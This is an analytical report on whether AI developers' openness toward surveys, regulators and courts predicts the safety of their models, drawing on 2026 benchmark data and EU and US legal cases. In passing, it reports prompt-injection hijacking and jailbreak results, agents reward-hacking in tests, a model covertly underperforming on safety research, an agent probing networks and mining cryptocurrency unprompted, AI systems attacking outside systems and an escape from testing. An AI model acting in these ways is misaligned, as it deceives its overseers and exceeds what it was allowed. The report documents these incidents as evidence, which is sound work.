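The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough version of the test. The comparisons below are original calculations from its published grades and scores, not findings of the Future of Life Institute. They use Current Harms, the area of the index that depends least on companies' own statements. Four of the area's nine indicators are benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, from universities and non-profits. The other five cover watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use and safeguards against tampering.

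HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. TrustLLM also covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, combines six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can manipulate it.

| Developer | Answered 2026 survey | Current Harms grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
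|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- (2.7) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.0) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.0) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Zhipu | Yes | C- (1.7) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Meta | Yes | D- (0.7) | None | None | None | None |
| Alibaba | No | C- (1.7) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek | No | D- (0.7) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
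| xAI | No | F (0) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral | No | F (0) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.8 on Current Harms, and the four that did not averaged 0.6. Of the 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine, only five (4%) give a total as low as that of the four that did not answer, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

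But the experts had the survey replies while grading, so they knew which companies had answered. Some replies also covered matters they were grading, such as OpenAI's description of how it responds to incidents. The grading sheet lists survey answers about emergency drills under Alibaba's name, although Alibaba sent no reply, so the experts may have credited Alibaba with another company's procedures.

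The two groups also differ in other ways. Four of the five companies that answered are American, compared with one of the four that did not. A small company may lack the staff for both surveys and safety work. DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of their most advanced models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains why that can make a model riskier. But releasing weights is also a form of openness, and Zhipu does it too.

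There are also exceptions. Alibaba did not answer but scored a full point higher than Meta, which did. One expert marked Meta down over children's safety, citing a $375 million penalty in New Mexico. A jury there had found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, so this part of the grade is not specifically about an AI model.

### The same comparison with benchmark scores

Benchmark scores do not depend on the experts' opinion of a company. The institute had no benchmark scores for Meta, which leaves eight companies, four that answered and four that did not. There are 70 ways to pick four companies out of eight.

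| Benchmark | Average of those that answered | Average of those that did not | The same without Mistral | Groups of four that do as badly as the silent ones, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 17 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7 |
| TrustLLM | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 13 |
| CAIS (lower is better) | 47.3 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 6 |

The silent companies did worse on all four benchmarks, but chance could explain these gaps more easily than it could explain the gap in grades. Mistral accounts for much of the difference. The four benchmarks also cover the same eight companies, so their results are not independent.

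Google's HELM Safety average shows how easily these results could change. It leaves out a score of zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing would earn more than zero, so the scoring software probably failed to recognise the model's answers. Mistral's score on that test, 0.14, is also worse than guessing but does count towards its average. If we leave the test out for every company, the silent companies average slightly higher than the others, at 0.90 to 0.89.

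The other error works in the opposite direction. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores it is supposed to summarise. If the true average is about 0.83, only three of the 70 possible groups do as badly as the silent companies.

Google answered the survey and xAI didn't, but their models did about equally well on most benchmarks. xAI's model did much better on the CAIS set of dangerous virology questions, where a lower score is better. It scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's 42.3, while Google's scored 99.5. Yet Google received a C for Current Harms and xAI an F, so the difference must come mostly from the other indicators, particularly the sexual images that people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Those images did harm that the benchmarks did not predict, and the institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a minimum.

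### Measuring openness first

The July comparison also measures openness and safety at nearly the same time. The replies to the December 2025 survey come closer to the ideal of measuring openness first. The five companies that answered that survey averaged 1.7 on Current Harms the following July, and the three that did not averaged 1.0. Of the 56 possible groups of three from these eight companies, 11 (20%) have an average that low, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

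The result is weaker mainly because xAI answered in December, so a buyer who sorted companies by their December replies would have put it in the safer group. But in January 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images. Researchers estimate that they made about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

The FMTI is another measure of openness that predates the benchmark results, which the institute collected in May 2026. Seven developers have both a 2025 transparency score and benchmark scores. The correlation between their transparency and benchmark rankings is about 0.3 for HELM Safety, 0.4 for CAIS, 0.5 for AIR-Bench and 0.6 for TrustLLM. Correcting Google's AIR-Bench figure would raise the AIR-Bench correlation to about 0.65. With only seven developers, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

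For the same seven companies, however, the correlation between transparency and the experts' Current Harms grades is 0.95. Open companies may have better records on incidents and privacy, which the benchmarks don't cover. Or the experts may have thought better of companies that told them more, even when grading something other than transparency. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right.

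FMTI scores also vary little among the companies most relevant to severe risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and all five placed near the middle of its ranking. It suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, differences of a few points between these companies are probably weak evidence about their models.

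### Grok 4 and its missing system card

Individual cases can show what a developer did not disclose, if somebody later tests the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had joined other developers in May 2024 in promising to be open about their models' risk assessments. xAI's representatives did not answer when the magazine asked whether a card existed or would be released.

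Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before release and documented it, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI had no results to publish if Marks was right, but if Hendrycks was right, it withheld its results, like Grossman's seller, who knows how many apples are in the box and leaves off the label.

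Soon after the release, an anonymous user published *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, reporting that Grok 4 helped with requests it should have refused, even without elaborate tricks. This supports the suspicion raised by the missing card, but it is one person's informal test, and people rarely write up tests that find nothing alarming. The user also concludes that xAI had done little testing. Weak safeguards don't prove that, because xAI could have found the weaknesses and released the model anyway.

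Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* attributes Grok's notorious remarks about Hitler to earlier versions of the model. The remarks are therefore evidence about how xAI was run, but not about Grok 4, whose model card was missing.

xAI did publish a model card for the next version, Grok 4.1, in November 2025. That did not settle doubts about its safeguards. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 gave way for less than $300, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI held out.

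Bypassing the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. A buyer who judged developers' safeguards by whether they answered surveys would have been right to distrust xAI, which had stopped answering them, but wrong to trust Google, which had answered that year's survey.

Later tests show that companies that answer can differ widely from one another. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both developers had answered the July survey.

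The tracker covers 78 models and keeps its test questions private, so developers cannot train a model on the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another independent index the same week, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests under attack but still answer harmless ones. Researchers could compare both sets of results with the replies developers gave months earlier. The comparison would still include few companies, but openness would be measured before safety, as it should be, and the safety testers would not be the ones judging it.

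### US government tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not reply to the institute's survey in July 2025. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes two large gaps in safety.

The first concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

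A presidential plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that the report shows "American AI dominates". The politics probably influenced which companies it tested and how it described the results. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be a matter of wording. Open weights may not explain the gap either, because the American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public.

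A test from the CAIS collection supports the finding on hijacking. It measures how easily attackers can misuse or manipulate an AI agent, and a lower score is better. In May 2026, a newer DeepSeek model and Mistral's model both scored 90.9, and xAI's scored 90.1. Among the four companies that had answered the survey and had scores, the range was 41.5 for OpenAI to 75.8 for Zhipu. Alibaba had no score. Since xAI is American and Zhipu is Chinese, nationality does not explain this pattern.

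All three silent companies did worse on the hijacking test than all four that answered. If silence were unrelated to performance, the chance of this split on a single test would be 1 in 35. However, the four benchmarks contain 21 tests and categories, so one such result among them is not surprising. It suggests that researchers should repeat the hijacking comparison with more companies, and choose it as their main test before they see the results.

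DeepSeek has also combined silence with poor management. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, exposing more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek had no contact for reporting security problems, so Wiz's researchers sent messages to many addresses and to LinkedIn profiles they had guessed. They never received a reply, but DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour. Anyone judging only by the lack of a reply would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek had done nothing.

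### When disclosure makes a developer look worse

Incident counts don't measure safety independently of what developers disclose, because the public often learns of an incident only when the developer reports it. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which revealed that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without telling the people who assigned it. This fault is troubling, and publishing it made OpenAI look worse. Another developer whose model behaved the same way would have a cleaner public record if it said nothing or never checked.

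Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, but it has published a similar account. Its researchers reported in a paper that an experimental agent called ROME began probing internal networks during training and used some of the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity. The institute's experts praised the company's openness about the incident. A buyer who recorded only that Alibaba did not reply would have missed one of the more candid reports from any developer.

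In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes an escape from testing at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest grades in that month's AI Safety Index. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face attack added to researchers' fears that safety work was falling behind.

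A developer that answered a survey could still have a serious incident. The most capable models can do more damage when something goes wrong, and in this case their developers also happened to be relatively open. A study that counted known incidents without adjusting for capability could therefore make openness look dangerous.

### Evidence that only an assessor saw

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows why it matters who has received an answer. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help probably caused most of the speed-up.

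Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Verrecchia had this kind of harm from disclosure in mind, and it could apply however safe the company's models were. Readers cannot check the missing evidence, but METR, an independent assessor, could examine it and publish a conclusion based on it. A researcher who scored the public document for completeness would record a non-answer even though METR had received an answer.

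METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and judged that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Readers would have had little reason to suspect this, because Anthropic had addressed the subject and left no visible gaps. METR could correct the impression because it had seen internal data. A buyer who counted the August report as a full answer and the redacted assessment as a partial one would have trusted the less accurate document more.

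## How regulators, courts and public buyers treat a failure to answer

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it, but regulators and courts can demand information that a developer does not want to share. If the developer still does not answer, the failure may be an offence in itself, a reason to investigate further, or a basis for a court to presume that the disputed fact is true.

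| Legal effect of a non-answer | Example | What the other side still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is an offence | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Only that the developer did not answer properly |
| The failure brings closer scrutiny | Extra information requests to developers that did not sign the EU's code of practice | Any breach or danger |
| A court presumes the disputed fact | A product defect, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive | The harm, and that the defect caused it |

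A fine for not answering is therefore not evidence that a model is dangerous, and an investigation shows only that someone wants an answer. A presumption does concern the product, but lawmakers may adopt one mainly to make companies hand over their documents.

### Italy's questions to DeepSeek

Italy's order against DeepSeek is probably the best-known case of a regulator acting on an AI developer's poor reply. In late January 2025, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, about how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data. Millions of people had downloaded the app within days.

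On 28 January, the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies that run the service. According to its press release, *IA*, it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data on servers in China. It also asked what information had been used to train the system. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* adds that, if the companies had scraped data from websites, they had to explain what they had told the people concerned. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* gives the deadline for replying as 20 days.

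DeepSeek replied almost at once that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not apply to it. It did not answer the questions about data.

The Garante issued its order on 30 January, more than two weeks before the deadline it had set. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), dates DeepSeek's reply to 29 January, but the press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), says the reply arrived on the 30th and calls it "entirely unsatisfactory". On either date, the regulator rejected the reply within about a day.

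The Garante could act this fast because its officials could check the only reason DeepSeek had given for not answering the questions. They found that the app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked for anyone who had already registered. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante concluded that it applied to DeepSeek.

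### What the order decided

The Garante found six kinds of breach.

| Finding | Part of the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The reply did not clarify the main facts about DeepSeek's use of data | Article 31, on cooperating with regulators |
| The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English | Articles 12 to 14 |
| The policy gave no precise legal basis for each use of data | Article 6 |
| Users lacked the information they needed to exercise their rights | Chapter III |
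| DeepSeek stored data in China without the required safeguards | Article 32 |
| DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU | Article 27 |

Only the breach of Article 31 came from the inadequate reply. For most of the other breaches, officials relied on DeepSeek's published privacy policy, which stated that the company kept data in China. They did not presume that DeepSeek was hiding something worse. The inadequate reply probably also made the matter seem more urgent. D'Ottavio writes that it increased suspicions about the company's lack of transparency.

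The order immediately banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy while a fuller investigation went ahead. Disobeying it is a criminal offence. The Garante did not assess the model's behaviour, including whether the chatbot gave false or dangerous answers or how easily an attacker could manipulate it. The US government published its tests of DeepSeek's models eight months after the order. Romano notes that the Garante relied only on privacy law because the relevant parts of the AI Act did not yet apply.

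A buyer who read about the ban could therefore conclude that DeepSeek had launched its service with poor privacy compliance and had dealt badly with a regulator. These are signs of a poorly run developer, and a hospital or bank that planned to send personal data to DeepSeek's servers had good reason to take them seriously. They matter much less to a company that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, because its data never reaches DeepSeek.

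*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later, and *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes it as continuing in March 2026. The summary of the regulator's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (Garante privacy, 2026), mentions the ban but no result from the investigation.

### The same company answered other authorities

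South Korea's privacy regulator sent DeepSeek similar questions in the same month, but Christakis and Raj describe a very different response. On 31 January, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched. It withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February, appointed a local representative and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned on 28 April.

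These answers exposed practices that the Italian order does not mention. The Korean regulator established that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, without the users' consent. DeepSeek blocked new transfers on 10 April. With answers, the Korean regulator found a worse problem than the Italian regulator had found without them, and got it fixed.

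DeepSeek was slower elsewhere in Europe. It added a section for European users to its privacy policy two weeks after the Italian ban, but appointed an EU representative only on 28 May 2025, a week after Greece's regulator ordered it to. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany because DeepSeek had not complied with an earlier request. Neither company removed it.

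Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated where it faced a credible threat and wanted the market. Korea's regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing regulators in a dozen countries at once. Another possibility is that DeepSeek learned from Italy that a flat denial could lead to a ban, since its admission to the Koreans came one day after the Italian ban.

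DeepSeek later answered a second Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces consumer law. In April 2025, the AGCM opened a case over whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. AGCM (2025) records that DeepSeek attended a hearing in September, answered a request for information and offered commitments. These included permanent warnings and terms of use in Italian, and work to reduce hallucinations. The AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that it had closed the case without finding an infringement.

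Of the Italian cases, this one dealt most closely with the model's behaviour, and DeepSeek answered. It told the AGCM that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and described the methods it used to reduce them. Its submission also undermined its January 2025 claim to the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market. The AGCM's decision, citing DeepSeek, says that people in Italy had been able to use the web version since November 2023.

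The decision also suggests that the service remained reachable despite the ban. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" into DeepSeek and recorded its friendly reply.

### How Italy handled ChatGPT

Italy had blocked ChatGPT in much the same way in March 2023, but OpenAI responded differently. On 12 April, the regulator published its conditions for lifting the block (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*) and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet the main ones. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, state a valid legal basis for training on it, let people object or have false statements about them corrected, and ask users their age.

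ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI sent the regulator an account of the changes it had made and that the block ended on 28 April. The block lasted about four weeks, whereas DeepSeek's ban has lasted almost two years.

OpenAI's cooperation did not settle whether it had broken the law. In November 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million for early practices, including training without a proper legal basis and failing to report a data breach. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that OpenAI had by then established an Irish subsidiary, so the case belonged to Ireland's regulator. The court did not consider whether the accusations were true.

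Both companies disputed the Garante's authority, and OpenAI won. A developer that disputes a regulator's jurisdiction may be stalling, but it may also be right. The objection is more convincing when the developer names the regulator that does have jurisdiction and answers its questions.

### Information requests under the AI Act

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models (the law's term for foundation models) for the technical documents the law requires them to keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline.

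Under Article 101, a developer commits an offence if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

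The same maximum penalty applies to a breach of the developer's main duties, such as assessing severe risks, so a developer cannot lower its maximum penalty by refusing to answer in order to hide such a breach. In Verrecchia's terms, the law adds a cost to silence that outweighs most of the costs of answering.

A refusal can lead to more than a fine. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as graduated powers that begin with information requests. Under this system, a non-answer prompts officials to investigate the model by other means, which is more useful to the public than guessing what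 the silence means.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, had described informal discussions with them as its "first tool of choice" on a Commission help page. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, founded Prighter, the firm that DeepSeek chose as its EU representative.

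The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without being fined, although it must not give false information. The wording of Article 101 has no such exception, so a developer that relied on the title and did not answer would be taking a considerable risk.

The EU sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, adds that the copyright questions went especially to developers that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published the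 required summary of their training data. If so, earlier silence made a developer more likely to receive a formal demand about copyright.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent written questions to the two companies after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

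OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest grades in that summer's AI Safety Index and had answered its survey. Receiving a formal request is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secretive, because regulators have the most reason to question companies whose models are highly capable or have just been involved in an incident.

The Act also requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. A vendor that does not receive this information can complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The housing office that wanted an error rate could not use this channel, because it only uses the finished product, but it could ask whether its vendor had complained.

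### Developers that did not sign the code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how they could meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

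A developer that does not sign the code must still obey the law, and under the Commission's guidelines of the same month it is expected to explain how, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. For developers that sign, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

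The Commission applies closer scrutiny without presuming guilt. It asks more questions because it lacks information, much as US bank supervisors expect a bank to treat a vendor's non-answer as a gap to manage. A developer can end the extra scrutiny by answering well.

Signing the code is weak evidence of openness. Mistral signed it but did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, while Meta rejected the code but answered the survey.

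### US subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed sending demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

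A company that receives such a demand must respond, but the FTC cannot directly punish a refusal. The company may first ask the agency to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to persuade a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order.

The FTC generally keeps the documents it receives confidential but publishes a company's petition to cancel a demand, so a formal objection draws more attention than an answer, the opposite of what happens in a survey. Outsiders may hear about the objections but not the answers, and could wrongly conclude that only the developers that objected had problems.

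The subpoenas themselves do not show that either company deceived anyone. The FTC issues them to find out whether a breach has taken place.

The agency can also question a whole industry. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to report on how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The companies are legally required to answer. But unless the government goes to court, the penalty for filing late is only a few hundred dollars a day, which is trivial for companies of this size.

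### A letter from five senators

Members of Congress also write to developers, usually without any power to make them reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, but individual members can only ask and publicise what happens.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, sent OpenAI a list of questions about safety and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. They asked whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and whether it would let government agencies test its next foundation model before release. They set a deadline of 13 August.

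OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the 20% commitment covered safety work across the company over several years and had never been meant for a single team. But OpenAI had made the promise in July 2023 when it announced a new team to work on controlling highly capable AI, and it had disbanded that team in May 2024. Kwon's reply sounded like a yes, but he did not say whether the team had ever received its share. Readers who did not remember the original promise could easily have missed this, like the listeners in the dodging experiments.

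OpenAI's answer about testing was easier to check. The company said it was working with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body since renamed CAISI, on early access to its next model. On 29 August, the institute announced that it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after their release.

The institute's own negotiations probably did more than the senators' letter to bring about OpenAI's agreement, since Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement on the same day without having received the letter. The letter did put OpenAI's intention on record, so anyone could check a month later whether the company had followed through.

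Members of Congress who are dissatisfied with a reply usually respond with more questions. OpenAI faced no penalty for its vague answer about computing power. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent the company another letter, asking how it protects whistleblowers.

### When an EU court presumes a defect

A failure to disclose has a much more direct effect under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under its preamble, a substantial software update counts as a new product from the date of the update, so AI products that change often may come under the new rules quickly.

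Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an insulin pump whose AI software sets the dose. The pump gives her too much, she collapses, and she sues the manufacturer. Normally she would have to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But she does not have the manufacturer's test results or its records of other failures.

Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and the pump's log of doses. The court then limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. Under the preamble, defendants are also expected to compile new documents from information they already have, so a manufacturer could not refuse merely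 because nobody had yet counted the failures.

If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The woman still has to prove her injury and show that the defect caused it, although the court will presume causation if the injury is typical of such a defect.

The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the software worked correctly and that she had entered the wrong weight, or by producing good test results. The most convincing rebuttal will often be the evidence it withheld, so a manufacturer with a sound product has a strong reason to disclose that evidence from the start, as in Grossman's theory.

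Trade secrets do not excuse a company from answering, but the court must consider them when deciding how much disclosure to order. The court can protect the secrets, for example, by letting only a few people read the documents or attend the hearing, or by allowing access to a redacted version.

A manufacturer might instead hand over thousands of pages that the woman cannot use. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect despite the disclosure if she shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for her to prove.

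### Why a presumption can be stronger than the evidence

Civil courts generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, though the exact standard varies between countries. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the pump was defective, which is odds of 3 to 7. If makers of defective pumps are twice as likely to withhold evidence as makers of sound ones, the refusal raises the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%, and the woman would still lose. Makers of defective pumps would have to be more than about 2.3 times as likely to withhold evidence for the refusal to bring the probability over 50%.

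Under the presumption, the court treats the pump as defective whatever the ratio is, so it doesn't need that calculation. This could be unfair to a company with an innocent reason for refusing. But a manufacturer that defies a court order has been told exactly what to produce, has been offered protection for its secrets and knows it may lose the case. Few makers of sound pumps would refuse in those circumstances, so the true ratio is probably well above 2.3. Leaving a voluntary survey blank is not comparable to defying a court order.

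The rule is also fairly lenient toward a company that does not know the answer, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A vendor that never received the developer's training data should not face the presumption for failing to produce it. The injured person may also be able to sue the developer, since the directive covers makers of defective components.

Many deployers will get no help from the directive because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The housing office could not use it to recover the cost of wrong letters, and a tenant whose only loss was overpaid rent could not claim either.

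The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a company was careless if it withheld evidence about a high-risk AI system. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still mostly governs claims that depend on a developer's carelessness.

### Adverse inference in US courts

American courts can draw a similar conclusion, called an adverse inference, which comes from English law. In *Armory v Delamirie*, decided in 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Because the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting. Grossman applied the same reasoning to buyers about two and a half centuries later.

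US federal courts treat a party that disobeys an order differently from one that has lost the evidence. If a developer ignores an order to hand over documents, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat the disputed facts as established, stop the company from presenting certain arguments, or decide the whole case against it. The judge may choose whether to impose these sanctions, whereas an EU court must presume a defect once the directive's conditions are met.

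Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a company should have kept for a lawsuit but lost through carelessness. The judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case, but can presume that the records were unfavourable, or let a jury presume it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. Until 2015, some courts also allowed this presumption for negligence.

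The change makes sense, because a developer that deletes test records to hide them probably feared what they showed, while one that loses them through poor organisation may not know what they showed.

US courts also refuse to draw conclusions from some failures to answer. A company can generally withhold confidential communications with its lawyers without a jury holding this against it, because the rule is meant to encourage companies to seek legal advice. If a developer declines to hand over a lawyer's memo on its training data, the court will not presume that the memo contains an admission of copyright infringement.

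Judges can also test a developer's reasons for withholding information. In the copyright lawsuits that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York, OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, citing its users' privacy. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court accepted that privacy was a real concern but found a way to protect it, an option that a researcher who sends a questionnaire does not have.

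### What US agencies require before they buy

Governments are also large customers, and they can refuse to buy from a vendor that does not answer. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued a memo on buying large language models, numbered M-26-04. It tells agencies to obtain at least the following from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
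- model, system or data cards
- resources to help users understand the product
- a way for users to report problems.

An agency can ask for more information if needed, including what the developer did in training, how the model performed in evaluations, which controls the agency can apply and what other companies have changed. This helps an agency that buys through a reseller check whether the product still matches the developer's documents.

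The memo implements a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Its main purpose is to check that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, so a vendor can satisfy it without saying much about cyberattacks or rare failures. The order also directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights and other sensitive technical data, so a vendor that keeps its weights private has not failed to answer.

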